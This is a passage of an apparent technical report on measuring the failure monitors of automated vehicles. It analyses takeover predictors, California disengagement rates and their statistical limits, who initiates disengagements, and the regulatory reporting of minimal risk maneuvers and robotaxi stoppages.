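The value of r was 1/2 in the balanced test and is 1/360 on the road. If takeovers happened once every ten hours, about 0.25% of the alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at one takeover an hour, the developer would have to cut f from 10% to 0.25%. A predictor that never raised an alarm would be 99.7% accurate on this fleet.

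Unbalanced test sets can have the same problem. In BATON, drivers took over 1,793 times in about 89 hours of assisted driving, so the three seconds before each takeover make up less than 2% of the driving time. But they make up 12% of the test clips for takeover detection. This is because Wang and colleagues sampled the moments before a takeover every half second and uneventful driving only every two seconds, up to a limit per trip. Wang and colleagues therefore also report false alarms per hour.

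### Predictors from 2018 to 2022

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, called their work the first attempt to predict the failures of an automated driving model. They divided about 150,000 video sequences of human driving in Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained a simple driving model on the first part to predict speed and steering from camera images. They then trained a predictor on the second part to recognize scenes in which the driving model would go wrong within the next two seconds, and tested both on the third. The separation matters because a driving model does unusually well on the scenes it was trained on, so its errors there would have been a poor guide to its failures on new scenes.

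No safety driver took over in this study. It counted a failure whenever the model's steering or speed differed from the human driver's by more than a threshold, which ranged from 5 to 10 degrees for steering and from 2 to 5 kilometers an hour for speed. Many failures were at intersections, partly because the model had no information about where the driver wanted to go. If the model predicted a left turn and the driver turned right, the study counted a failure, even though both turns may have been safe.

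Hecker and colleagues then assumed that a person would drive during the 10% of the time that the predictor rated most difficult. Compared with handing over at regular intervals, the "safety gain" was 7% with the strictest threshold and 53% with the loosest. The predictor clearly learned something about difficult scenes, but the figures measure agreement with a human driver, and they vary widely because the definition of failure changed.

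Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and BMW used real disengagements to predict failures. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020) treated the car as a black box and learned from data recorded up to ten seconds before each disengagement. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2021) looked for patterns in the car's planned paths. It drew on more than 2,600 disengagements from over six months of BMW test drives.

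One of the researchers, Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, combined these approaches in his doctoral thesis and compared the inputs:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vehicle state, such as speed, steering and acceleration | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three | 89.1% |

Seven seconds before the disengagement, the combined version still detected more than 86% of failures and raised alarms in just under 15% of successful sequences. That much warning would be very useful to a driver, but if the predictor decided once every ten seconds, a 15% false-positive rate would produce about 54 false alarms in an hour of uneventful driving.

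The published figures do not show how often the BMW cars needed help. According to Tech Briefs, BMW evaluated an earlier version on 14 hours of automated driving with around 2,500 interventions. Taken literally, that is one intervention every 20 seconds. The 14 hours are probably the total length of the clips, since 2,500 ten-second failures and an equal number of ten-second successes total 13.9 hours. If so, the test set was balanced, and the figures are of little use for estimating how many of the alarms would be correct on the road.

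Kuhn also describes an experiment in which Fridman and colleagues ran a second steering network alongside Tesla's Autopilot and treated disagreement between the two as a warning. They predicted Autopilot's disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy, but this figure, too, is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of clips. Kuhn summarizes a simulator study by Michelmore and colleagues that is easier to interpret. When their driving model's uncertainty rose above a threshold, a crash followed within five seconds 73% of the time. This is the share of alarms that were correct, although a high share is easier to reach if the simulated car crashes often.

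The Munich researchers did not sort their disengagements by need. In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) write that either a person or an automatic safety measure could trigger them. TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* quotes Kuhn as saying that every potentially critical situation on a test drive provides a new training example. This makes the data easy to collect, but a predictor trained on automatic disengagements learns to predict when another monitor will trigger, including its false alarms. If the training data had included disengagements caused by Pony.ai's faulty location check, the predictor would have been trained to predict rounding errors.

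### Takeovers in ordinary cars

The BATON benchmark tests predictors using data from 150 drivers of cars with driver assistance, nearly all using openpilot's steering with the manufacturer's cruise control. Wang and colleagues count any lasting switch-off of the steering or speed assistance as a takeover, whatever the reason. They test each predictor on drivers left out of its training data.

Researchers have found that most of a predictor's apparent ability to anticipate takeovers can come from data on the driver's hand and foot movements. Drivers often start to brake or steer before the assistance is recorded as off. In ADAS-TO, they did so in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. A predictor that uses pedal data may therefore be detecting a takeover that has already begun. It would score well but be useless as an alarm,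 because the driver is already responding.

BATON separates the two abilities with two tests. In one, the predictor uses the driver's inputs. In the other, Wang and colleagues remove those inputs and use only data from at least one second before the driver's first action. They measure performance by average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over alarm thresholds. Random guessing would score about the same as the share of clips that precede a takeover.

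| | Random guessing | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's inputs visible | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Driver's inputs hidden | 0.035 | 0.070 |

With a limit of one false alarm per hour, the best predictor detected 28% of takeovers when given the driver's inputs and about 2% without them. Larger models and longer recordings, of up to 60 seconds, didn't help. The test without driver inputs included only 92 takeovers, so the 2% figure is uncertain, but chance alone cannot explain such a large gap.

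In the better result, the predictors did well when only the steering assistance switched off. But when steering and speed assistance ended together, which Wang and colleagues consider the most important type for safety, average precision per takeover fell from 0.72 to 0.05.

Openpilot's driving model also predicts its own disengagements. On five test trips with 30 takeovers, its average precision was 0.29, compared with 0.77 for one of the researchers' simpler predictors. The comparison is small, and their predictor had access to data on the driver's pedal use and steering.

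These results are hard to reconcile with the success reported from Munich. The difference in measures explains only part of the gap. If 3.5% of clips preceded a takeover, a predictor with Kuhn's 86% detection rate and 15% false-positive rate would be right in about 17% of its alarms, still well above BATON's 7%. BMW's test cars may have failed in more recognizable ways, or the uneventful clips may have come from easier roads than the disengagements, so that a predictor could succeed by recognizing the type of road. BATON also includes takeovers that have nothing to do with failure. A driver who wants to leave at the next exit may give no sign of it until the last few seconds, and a monitor of the driving system shouldn't be expected to predict that takeover.

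### Habits and hazards

A predictor trained on takeovers learns when people take over. If drivers always switch off the assistance before a toll plaza, the predictor will learn to raise an alarm at toll plazas, and those alarms will count as correct.

Suppose a test set contains 100 takeovers, of which reviewers judge 20 to have been needed and 80 to have been habits. One predictor is good at spotting habits and another at spotting hazards:

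| | Needed takeovers detected | Habitual takeovers detected | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 8 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 80% |
| Predictor B | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 26% |

A developer who scores every takeover as a failure will choose predictor A, which misses more than half of the real trouble. Hazards that the driver failed to notice make the scoring even less accurate, because they remain in the uneventful part of the test set. If predictor B warns of one, the developer counts a false alarm.

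Wang and Zhou's results suggest how drivers' expectations affect takeover data. They used their model of how people brake after a takeover to estimate how a person would have braked just before it, while the assistance was still in control. They then compared the assisted car's looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap, with the looming the model predicted for a human driver. A car closing at 5 meters per second on a gap of 25 meters has a looming of 0.2 per second. Each 0.01 per second by which the assisted car's looming exceeded the prediction raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%, after allowing for speed and for how urgent the approach was.

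Drivers therefore seem to step in partly because the car brakes later than they would. A monitor trained on these takeovers learns to raise an alarm both when the car brakes too late and when its braking style just differs from the driver's. Adding this measure improved prediction only slightly, however. Across 1,887 approaches with 308 takeovers, it raised the chance of ranking a moment just before a takeover above an uneventful one from 75.6% to 76.5%.

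Drivers' individual habits also matter. BATON's five most frequent drivers account for 31% of its driving time, so a predictor may mostly learn their habits. When Wang and colleagues tested a predictor on later trips by drivers in its training data, average precision rose from 0.48 to 0.53 for detecting takeovers and from 0.24 to 0.45 for predicting when people would switch the assistance on. The larger gain makes sense because switching it on is largely a matter of preference. The small gain for takeovers is only weak evidence that habits are unimportant, because that predictor relied mainly on pedal and steering data, which look much the same whoever is driving.

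A developer can reduce the influence of habits by training and testing only on takeovers found to be necessary in a replay or by a reviewer. Such takeovers are rare. Waymo's 6.1 million miles included 27 that appear to have prevented a contact. If a monitor had given a timely alarm before 22 of these, its detection rate would be 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 92%. Including near misses and traffic violations would increase the number of cases, but also the number that depend on a reviewer's judgment.

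## Miles per disengagement: what the rates and trends support

For the companies that tested in California, outsiders have a yearly count of disengagements, the miles driven and a sentence or two about each event. They do not have the recordings, so they cannot check a company's alarms against the takeovers that were needed. Researchers have fitted curves to the counts and sorted the descriptions by cause.

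### The last full year of reports

The last complete set of reports covers 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025. Consumer Watchdog (2026) published figures from the DMV's data for three companies. The intervals in the last column were calculated from those figures for this report.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,300 to 99,300 |
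| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

A rough check supports the three mileages, which add up to 4.7 million. The state's total for the year was just over 9 million miles, of which 4.192 million were driverless, which leaves about 4.8 million with a safety driver. The three figures are therefore probably miles with a safety driver, from companies that did most of that testing.

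Consumer Watchdog does not split the counts by who started the disengagement, although companies had to report this. Its release describes Waymo's disengagements as the computer disengaging and Nuro's as human interventions, but either total may include both. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) repeats the agency's warning against using the reports to compare companies.

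### What chance can explain

The intervals assume that each company had a constant underlying rate and that its disengagements were independent of each other. The count then follows a Poisson distribution. For Zoox's 20 events, the interval runs between two expected counts:

P(20 or more events, if 12.22 are expected) = 2.5%

P(20 or fewer events, if 30.89 are expected) = 2.5%

Dividing Zoox's miles by these two numbers gives 99,300 and 39,300 miles per disengagement. The interval is wide because 20 is a small count.

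The three intervals do not overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain the ranking. At Waymo's rate, Zoox would have reported about 63 disengagements in the year instead of 20. But that difference is less than one takeover a week, and two companies with identical cars could easily differ by that much if they interpreted the reporting rule differently.

Disengagements are also probably not independent, because one bad software release can cause several of them. If Zoox's 20 disengagements had come in ten pairs, each with a single cause, the interval would widen to between 33,000 and 127,000 miles.

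Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024, when it had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles. The interval for that year is about 1,700 to 2,500, so chance does not explain this drop either. Consumer Watchdog took the drop as evidence that Nuro's technology was not ready for the robotaxi service that Uber planned with the company. That may be right, but the robotaxi was a new vehicle, and Nuro may have moved its testing to new equipment or harder streets, or told its drivers to be more careful. The interval accounts only for chance, so it can't be used to choose between these explanations.

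Differences in routes are just as hard to see, as The Robot Report noted about the 2023 figures. A yearly rate can also combine results from several versions of the software. Zoox told NHTSA in a recall report that all its vehicles on public roads, including test cars with safety drivers, had received new software by 17 April 2025. It replaced the software again on 21 May, according to another recall report. Suppose Zoox drove the same distance every day and had 16 of its 20 disengagements before 17 April. The old software would then have gone about 28,000 miles per disengagement and the later versions about 190,000, but the published rate would still be 60,682.

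Driverless miles can distort statewide figures for miles per disengagement. In the previous reporting year, companies drove 4,498,066 test miles, of which 552,895, or 12%, were driverless, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). A year later the share was nearly half. Suppose a fleet has one disengagement per 10,000 miles with safety drivers, then adds an equal number of driverless miles, in which nobody can take over. Its combined figure could rise to almost 20,000 miles per disengagement even if the cars didn't change.

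### Four explanations for the same rise

Even when the definition, routes and software schedule stay the same, miles per disengagement can rise for several reasons. In this invented example, a fleet drives 120,000 miles a year and reports every alarm that leads to a takeover and every takeover its drivers make for safety. Each row after the first shows a different change in the following year.

| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Needed driver takeovers | Needless driver takeovers | Hazards nobody caught | Miles per disengagement |
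|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 1,000 |
| The car drives better | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 1,333 |
| The monitor raises fewer false alarms | 40 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 1,333 |
| Engineers raise the alarm threshold | 25 | 15 | 30 | 20 | 9 | 1,333 |
| Drivers wait longer | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 1,333 |

The published figure improves by a third in each case. With the higher threshold, the monitor misses 39 of 64 hazards (61%), up from 24 (38%) in the first year, while the company's ranking improves. Drivers caught 30 of those 39 hazards, and nobody caught the other 9. When drivers wait longer, the monitor performs as before, but 14 hazards go unhandled instead of 4.

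Knowing whether the driver or the monitor started each disengagement would narrow the possible explanations. Drivers start 40 takeovers in the first year. That number falls to 10 if they wait longer before taking over, and rises to 50 if engineers raise the monitor's alarm threshold, because drivers then catch some of the hazards the monitor no longer flags. A company whose alarms fall while its driver takeovers rise should expect questions about its thresholds. However, the pattern would not appear if inattentive drivers missed those extra hazards.

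### Trends and growth curves

Waymo reported one disengagement per 5,128 miles in 2016, 11,017 in 2018 and roughly 30,000 in 2020. By 2025 the figure had fallen to 19,234, probably because Waymo had moved its most mature software into paid service, which the reports did not cover, leaving the test fleet with newer releases and less familiar roads. Someone who read only the reports would conclude that Waymo's technology had got worse since 2020.

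Drivers' growing trust may explain part of the earlier rise in miles per disengagement. Bloomfield and colleagues make this point about a fall from 195 to 76 disengagements per million miles between 2016 and 2019.

Some researchers use reliability-growth models to describe these trends. Software engineers developed such models for products in which faults are found and fixed over time, so that failures become rarer. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, applied them to four companies' disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. The reports from that period gave the day of each event, so the researchers could model the rate from day to day:

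expected events for one car on day t = λ(t) × miles driven that day

Here λ(t) is the rate per mile that all the company's cars share on that day. In one of the models, named after Musa and Okumoto, it follows the curve

λ(t) = b / (1 + abt)

where b is the starting rate and a determines how quickly it falls. Hong and colleagues also fitted two other standard curves and a flexible one that can bend several times.

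| Company | Cars | Miles | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Fitted trend per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 | From about 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 | From about 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony.ai | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 | From about 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 | Constant at about 0.6 |

Pony.ai's hundredfold improvement is the most striking result but also the least reliable. All its events in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little, so the starting rate of 10 depends on those two cars. The flexible curve fitted Pony.ai's data much better than the standard ones but had large uncertainty.

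Hong and colleagues found no sign that some cars within a fleet were more prone to disengagements than others. Their test could have detected only large differences, because Waymo had fewer than two disengagements per car and Cruise had about one for every two cars. They also had no data on speed, vehicle model or road type, and suggested collecting them. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a public repository that includes the cleaned data, so others can rerun the analysis.

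Extrapolating from a fitted rate is risky, as Zoox's reports show. The best of the standard models for Zoox showed no improvement, with a constant rate of 0.59 events per 1,000 miles. At that rate, Zoox would have had about 720 disengagements in its 2025 mileage, but it reported 20.

The main limitation for judging monitors is that each company's single curve combines alarms and driver takeovers. The reports stated who started each event, so researchers could fit two curves to see whether a falling total came from fewer alarms, fewer driver takeovers or both. False alarms would still be mixed with correct ones.

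Before *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues had fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They corrected the models' forecasts using past errors and found the corrected forecasts useful for planning road tests, but they argue against using them to decide whether a car is safe.

A downward trend does not guarantee that every update is an improvement. The prediction that matters for safety is the one for the newest software, and a growth model cannot account for a bad update until the disengagements arrive. Suppose a fleet has reached one disengagement per 20,000 miles and then installs a release that averages one per 5,000. The new release still has a 37% chance of driving its first 5,000 miles without a disengagement, and the model would keep forecasting improvement during those miles.

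Their other reason concerns the monitors and drivers themselves. How often a monitor succeeds depends on the kinds of failure it faces, and these change whenever the driving software does. Imagine a monitor that catches 90% of sensor faults and 20% of misjudged gaps in traffic:

| | Sensor faults | Misjudged gaps | Caught by the monitor | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 80 | 20 | 76 | 24 | 24% |
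| New software | 10 | 20 | 13 | 17 | 57% |

The new software is better, and the monitor misses fewer failures in total. But the unchanged monitor now misses more than half of the remaining failures, so a company cannot apply the miss rate it measured on the old version to the new one. Zhao and colleagues add that the safety drivers' vigilance changes with the software.

They do see a possible use for growth models in safety arguments, if someone first removes the needless takeovers from the log and adds the hazards that nobody noticed. The forecast could then be combined with other evidence, such as proof that a simple monitor works as designed. California's reports lack the information needed to make those corrections.

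The rate can also mislead when used to plan staffing for remote operators. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) uses California's disengagement rates to estimate how often a fleet would need these operators, with 11,154 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 5,205 for Cruise. The average American drives 13,476 miles a year, so at Waymo's rate a car driven that much would need help about once every ten months. But that rate covers only reportable disengagements. In some of the other handovers, the car might have needed help if nobody had been on board.

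### Who starts disengagements, and why

Disengagement reports mainly record what monitors detected if most disengagements are alarms, and what drivers noticed or feared if most are driver takeovers. The published shares of alarms and takeovers vary so much that neither description fits all the studies.

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* reports that Banerjee and colleagues found that drivers started about half of Waymo's disengagements from 2014 to 2016. In its two filings for those years, however, Waymo attributed only about a third to drivers. The same review reports that Boggs and colleagues, who studied the state's reports up to November 2018, classified 25% of their sample as started by people. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) describes the same work as finding that people started disengagements more often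 than the system did.

Different exclusions may explain the disagreement over Boggs and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues write that Apple and Uber filed identical descriptions of human-initiated disengagements hundreds of thousands of times, and they cite Boggs and colleagues as a reason for leaving both companies out. Because the two companies filed so many entries, including or excluding them could reverse the result.

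Zhang and colleagues collected reports from 2014 to 2020 and kept 14,282 after filtering. Three student workers marked the words that expressed a cause or an effect, and the researchers trained a language model to do the same. The model scored 0.90, where 1 means complete agreement with the students' labels. It can therefore find the cause stated in a sentence, but the company may have stated the wrong one.

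The analysis of causes covers 9,511 entries, and drivers started 82% of them. The share started by the system varies greatly with the type of problem:

| Cause given in the report | Started by the system | Started by the driver | Share started by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| General system fault | 429 | 560 | 43% |
| Planning | 775 | 1,423 | 35% |
| Localization and mapping | 106 | 221 | 32% |
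| Perception | 322 | 998 | 24% |
| Control | 71 | 2,291 | 3% |
| The test driver, such as discomfort | 0 | 1,534 | 0% |

The low share for control is the most useful clue about monitors in these studies. When a car steered or braked badly, the driver nearly always acted before the system did. Companies may have had few behaviour monitors for such errors, or drivers may feel a bad maneuver sooner than a monitor can confirm it. However, the percentages are not detection rates, and a few companies with many entries can dominate the table.

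Zhang and colleagues report a highly significant relationship between the cause of a disengagement and whether the driver or the system initiated it. This relationship follows partly from the categories, since the system can hardly initiate a disengagement caused by the driver's discomfort. In their table, faults in the driving system account for 71% of driver takeovers and the test driver for only 20%, which fits poorly with their explanation that drivers took over so often because of discomfort and a lack of trust.

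*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) summarizes a study by Sinha and colleagues of reports up to 2019. The study found that system-initiated disengagements became rarer as companies gained experience, while driver-initiated ones stayed frequent, and it cited a lack of trust as a cause. The same pattern would also appear if developers had fixed the faults that monitors detect but not those that only drivers notice.

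According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Boggs and colleagues found that a disengagement on a street was more likely to have been started by the driver than one on a freeway. This does not establish Ward's conclusion that streets pose fewer unforeseen challenges to the systems than freeways do, because the comparison covers only who started a disengagement once there was one. If the system started 20 of 100 disengagements on streets and 5 of 10 on freeways, its share would be lower on streets even though it had started four times as many there. Working out which roads cause more alarms would require the miles driven on each type, which companies did not have to report.

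The initiator field can also hide an alarm. In one entry Ward quotes, a driver took over by steering because the car had entered a fallback state immediately after the driver switched the system on. A company could record this disengagement as driver-initiated, even though the car's checks had apparently triggered the fallback. Researchers who count only system-initiated disengagements as alarms would then miss it.

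Ward found only 312 different descriptions among 6,584 entries in the 2023 reports. Each company generally used its own templates. One template gives the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue", which could describe almost any error. According to Ward, a study that tried to turn the reports up to 2022 into simulated test scenarios found that many lacked the detail needed to reconstruct the event.

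Ward used an algorithm to group the descriptions by topic. The largest group contained 54% of the entries, and in 1,926 of those the company blamed a wrong prediction that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. Ward treats this as a sign of how much work the technology still needs. But companies used different templates, so the algorithm may have sorted the entries partly by company. A sentence that one company pasted into hundreds of reports would then look like a common weakness of automated vehicles.

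### Disengagements and crashes

Ward cites a 2018 study by Favarò and colleagues that found one accident per 178 disengagements in reports up to January 2017. Banerjee and colleagues counted 42 crashes and 5,328 disengagements, or one per 127. Waymo's cars around Phoenix had 18 real contacts and more than 29,000 disengagements, or fewer than one per 1,600. That ratio is lower because Schwall and colleagues count every switch-off. The ratio depends heavily on which takeovers a study includes, so researchers cannot use it to convert disengagements into crashes.

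These ratios also do not show whether companies with higher disengagement rates crash more often, and neither do the correlations that some studies report. Banerjee et al. and Favarò et al. found that cumulative disengagements rose with cumulative miles, but running totals never decrease, so the two would correlate even if the rate per mile were falling. Dixit et al. found a strong correlation between autonomous miles and accidents, which mainly confirms that cars that drive more have more accidents.

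A proper test of how disengagements relate to crashes would compare their rates per mile across many companies and months, using one definition of each and adjusting for road type. It would need far more data than a single company produces. For example, at one accident per 178 disengagements, Waymo's 174 disengagements in 2025 would correspond to about one accident.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) converts Waymo's rate of one disengagement per 60,000 miles into a potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles, and compares the result favourably with human drivers. This assumes one accident for every 12.5 to 50 disengagements. Under the same assumption, Waymo's 2025 figure of 19,234 miles per disengagement gives an accident every 240,000 to 960,000 miles. Waymo would then appear about three times as dangerous as in the paper's estimate, even though neither calculation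 uses data on its crashes.

The mileage in the reports is more useful than the disengagement count for this purpose because researchers can use it to calculate crash or incident rates directly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides recorded incidents by the DMV's 23.4 million autonomous miles and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell slightly over time while the number of incidents rose slightly, which the study interprets as a sign that growing deployment, rather than growing risk, drives the number of incidents. But neither trend was statistically significant, so the data are also compatible with no change or a modest change in the other direction. The rate is too high if the incidents include any from paid service or other states, because the DMV's mileage covers neither.

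Zoox had the best disengagement rate of the three companies in 2025, but that rate is weak evidence about its cars without safety drivers. On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*. Such an event would probably not count as a disengagement, because there was no safety driver to take over, and Zoox reported it in a recall instead.

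## Stops, minimal risk maneuvers and remote help when nobody is at the wheel

A test car can hand control to its safety driver, but a driverless robotaxi can only slow down, pull over, stop or ask remote staff for help. These actions are therefore the visible signs that its monitor has raised an alarm. They are less clear than a takeover, because a car also slows and stops in ordinary driving. Problems the monitor misses are even harder to see, because nobody on board corrects them.

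### From a question to a tow truck

The mildest response is for the vehicle to ask remote assistance a question. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff worked. Aurora (2026) replied that its trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. According to Waymo's reply, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car can reject the advice.

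A more serious problem leads to a minimal risk maneuver. Many vehicles then drive on, with or without remote advice. The rest are stranded until a person drives or tows them away. Since 2026, California has called this vehicle immobilization if it happens in an active travel lane.

| What happens | Who records it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle asks a question and gets an answer | The company | Almost nothing |
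| The vehicle performs a minimal risk maneuver | The company; in Level 3 cars, also a recorder on board | Very little |
| A robotaxi is stuck for two minutes or more | The company, which reports it to California's utility regulator | Redacted reports |
| Somebody has to retrieve the vehicle | The company, and sometimes the city | Scattered counts |
| The vehicle makes an error without an alarm | Police, federal agencies, residents or the company | Collisions, citations and complaints |

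Outsiders know most about the alarms that ended badly. When a car requests remote help with a closed street and gets an answer in five seconds, only the company knows about the request. The bus driver and passengers also find out if the answer comes so late that the car blocks their bus, although the monitor did the same thing in both cases.

A count of minimal risk maneuvers also doesn't show whether each maneuver reduced the risk. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall report, its software mistook the impact for a side collision and made the car pull over. The car dragged her about 20 feet. The system had correctly detected a collision but responded wrongly, and a simple count would treat this pull-over like any other.

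### The recorder in a Level 3 car

UN Regulation 157, which has applied since 2021, covers Level 3 cars that keep their lane on motorways. It originally limited them to 60 kilometers an hour, and an amendment raised the limit to 130.

When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a takeover request and must escalate it within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal risk maneuver no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally braking at no more than 4 meters per second squared. After a severe failure, it may start the maneuver at once.

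These limits determine how early a monitor must give a warning. At 130 kilometers an hour, a car travels 361 meters in ten seconds and needs another 163 meters to stop at the maximum normal braking. The monitor therefore has to detect the end of the usable road more than half a kilometer ahead. At 60 kilometers an hour, about 200 meters are enough, so a monitor that warns in time at that speed could warn too late at 130.

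The regulation also requires a recorder that stores time-stamped events. These include every activation and deactivation, every takeover request with its type of cause, the start of each minimal risk maneuver, emergency maneuvers, severe failures and detected collisions. The categories separate planned requests, such as those before a motorway exit, from unplanned events and system failures. An analyst could use the order of the entries to sort them:

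| Entries in the recorder | What they may mean |
|---|---|
| Planned request, then the driver takes over | The trip reached a known limit of the operational design domain |
| Request after a system failure, then the driver takes over | Correct alarm or false alarm |
| Request, then a minimal risk maneuver ten seconds later | The same two possibilities, with a driver who did not respond |
| The driver overrides the system without a request | Possible miss, or the driver just wanted to drive |
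| Collision without an earlier request | Possible miss, or a collision that no alarm could have prevented |

This log is better than California's old disengagement reports in one respect, because a planned exit doesn't look like a failure. But the required entries include no camera images, so an analyst can't tell whether an unplanned request was needed. The timestamps are also accurate only to within a second, too coarse for judging a last-moment alarm.

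National law determines who may read the recorder in the car. The manufacturer has to monitor its cars in use and report critical incidents to the authority that approved them, but the regulation does not require anyone to add up the takeover requests and publish the total. California's disengagement reports did not provide that total either when Mercedes-Benz received permission in 2023 to offer a Level 3 system to customers there, because the California DMV did not require the reports under deployment permits.

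### In-service reports in Europe

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets approval rules for vehicles that need no driver. Manufacturers must report serious safety problems promptly and summarize the system's performance in use at regular intervals. Reportable events include driving outside the operational design domain, failing to reach a minimal risk condition when one was necessary, and remote operator involvement related to a major failure.

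A failure to reach a minimal risk condition is more informative than a stop, because it shows that the final fallback did not work. However, the category leaves out successful stops after false alarms, so a manufacturer could halve or double its false alarms without changing the number of reported failures. The reports go to the authorities, and the regulation does not require publication, so Europe has no public equivalent of California's list.

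The United Nations has also been working on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which would require a safety case and monitoring and reporting in use. A working party approved a draft in January 2026, and the UN's vehicle forum was due to vote on it in June. New UN vehicle regulations take at least six months to come into force after a vote, so this one could not have produced any field reports by October 2026, even if the vote happened on schedule.

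### San Francisco's own list of stopped cars

San Francisco's agencies started collecting reports of stopped robotaxis because nobody else was publishing them. In a January 2023 letter to the state, they counted 92 unplanned stops in travel lanes between late May and the end of December 2022, most of them on streets with public transport. The count depended on people noticing and reporting stopped cars, so a car that blocked a quiet street at four in the morning was probably less likely to be included than one that blocked a tram.

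The letter also described three occasions when Cruise's remote staff called 911 because a passenger wasn't responding. Emergency crews went out and found that the passengers had been asleep. Cruise could have counted each false alarm as a minor remote session, even though the fire department had to treat it as an emergency call.

The agencies could not turn their list into a rate. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger service, gives some mileage in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Driverless passenger service averaged less than 10,000 miles a quarter before December 2022 and passed 672,000 in the summer of 2023. With growth like that, the number of stops could rise tenfold while the rate per mile fell by more than four fifths. Passenger mileage is also the wrong denominator, because robotaxis drove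 test miles without passengers and could get stuck then too.

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand. San Francisco's transport agency objected that the commission had acknowledged the risks but imposed no conditions for measuring them (SFMTA, 2023). At the time, companies reported collisions, citations and complaints to the CPUC, but not the details of stops without a collision.

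In May 2023, CPUC staff proposed that companies report every time a vehicle reached a minimal risk condition, which would have come close to a count of minimal risk maneuvers. The rule adopted in November 2024 instead covers "stoppage events", in which a vehicle is stopped for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside assistance.

Minimal risk conditions and stoppage events overlap only partly. A robotaxi that pulls over after a fault and drives on a minute later has reached a minimal risk condition, but its stop is too short to count as a stoppage event. A three-minute wait for advice at a confusing junction does count as one, even if no equipment has failed. The rule also counts a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour one, unless readers can see the durations.

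The public mostly can't see the data on service interruptions reported to the CPUC. When the CPUC adopted the reporting rule, it said the data would "inform public understanding" of these interruptions (CPUC, 2024). Waymo then claimed confidentiality for parts of its reports. The CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page, last updated in August 2026, still showed those parts redacted in the reports for the second quarter of 2026, with the claims under review.

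### How often the cars ask for help

Cruise gave an unusually direct answer to this question. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that its staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wrote the same month that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The first figure sounds alarming and the second reassuring, but they can describe the same fleet:

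share of time = requests per mile × miles per hour × hours per request

If the cars averaged 10 miles an hour in city traffic, one request every 2.5 to 5 miles would be two to four requests an hour. At three requests an hour, 3% of the time is 36 seconds per request, which is plausible for a person who has to look at the scene and draw a path.

The unit used affects which changes a reader can see. In this invented example, a fleet drives 10,000 miles at an average of 10 miles an hour, makes 2,000 trips and sends 2,000 requests of 36 seconds each. Each row after the first changes one thing, while the monitors stay the same.

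| | Miles per request | Requests per trip | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fleet | 5 | 1 | 2% |
| Staff answer twice as fast | 5 | 1 | 1% |
| Passengers take trips twice as long | 5 | 2 | 2% |
| Traffic flows twice as fast | 5 | 1 | 4% |
| The company counts only the half of requests that staff answered | 10 | 0.5 | 1% |

Requests per mile are the most useful of the three for judging monitors, because staff speed and trip length don't affect them. But the last row shows that the company must also say what it counts as a request.

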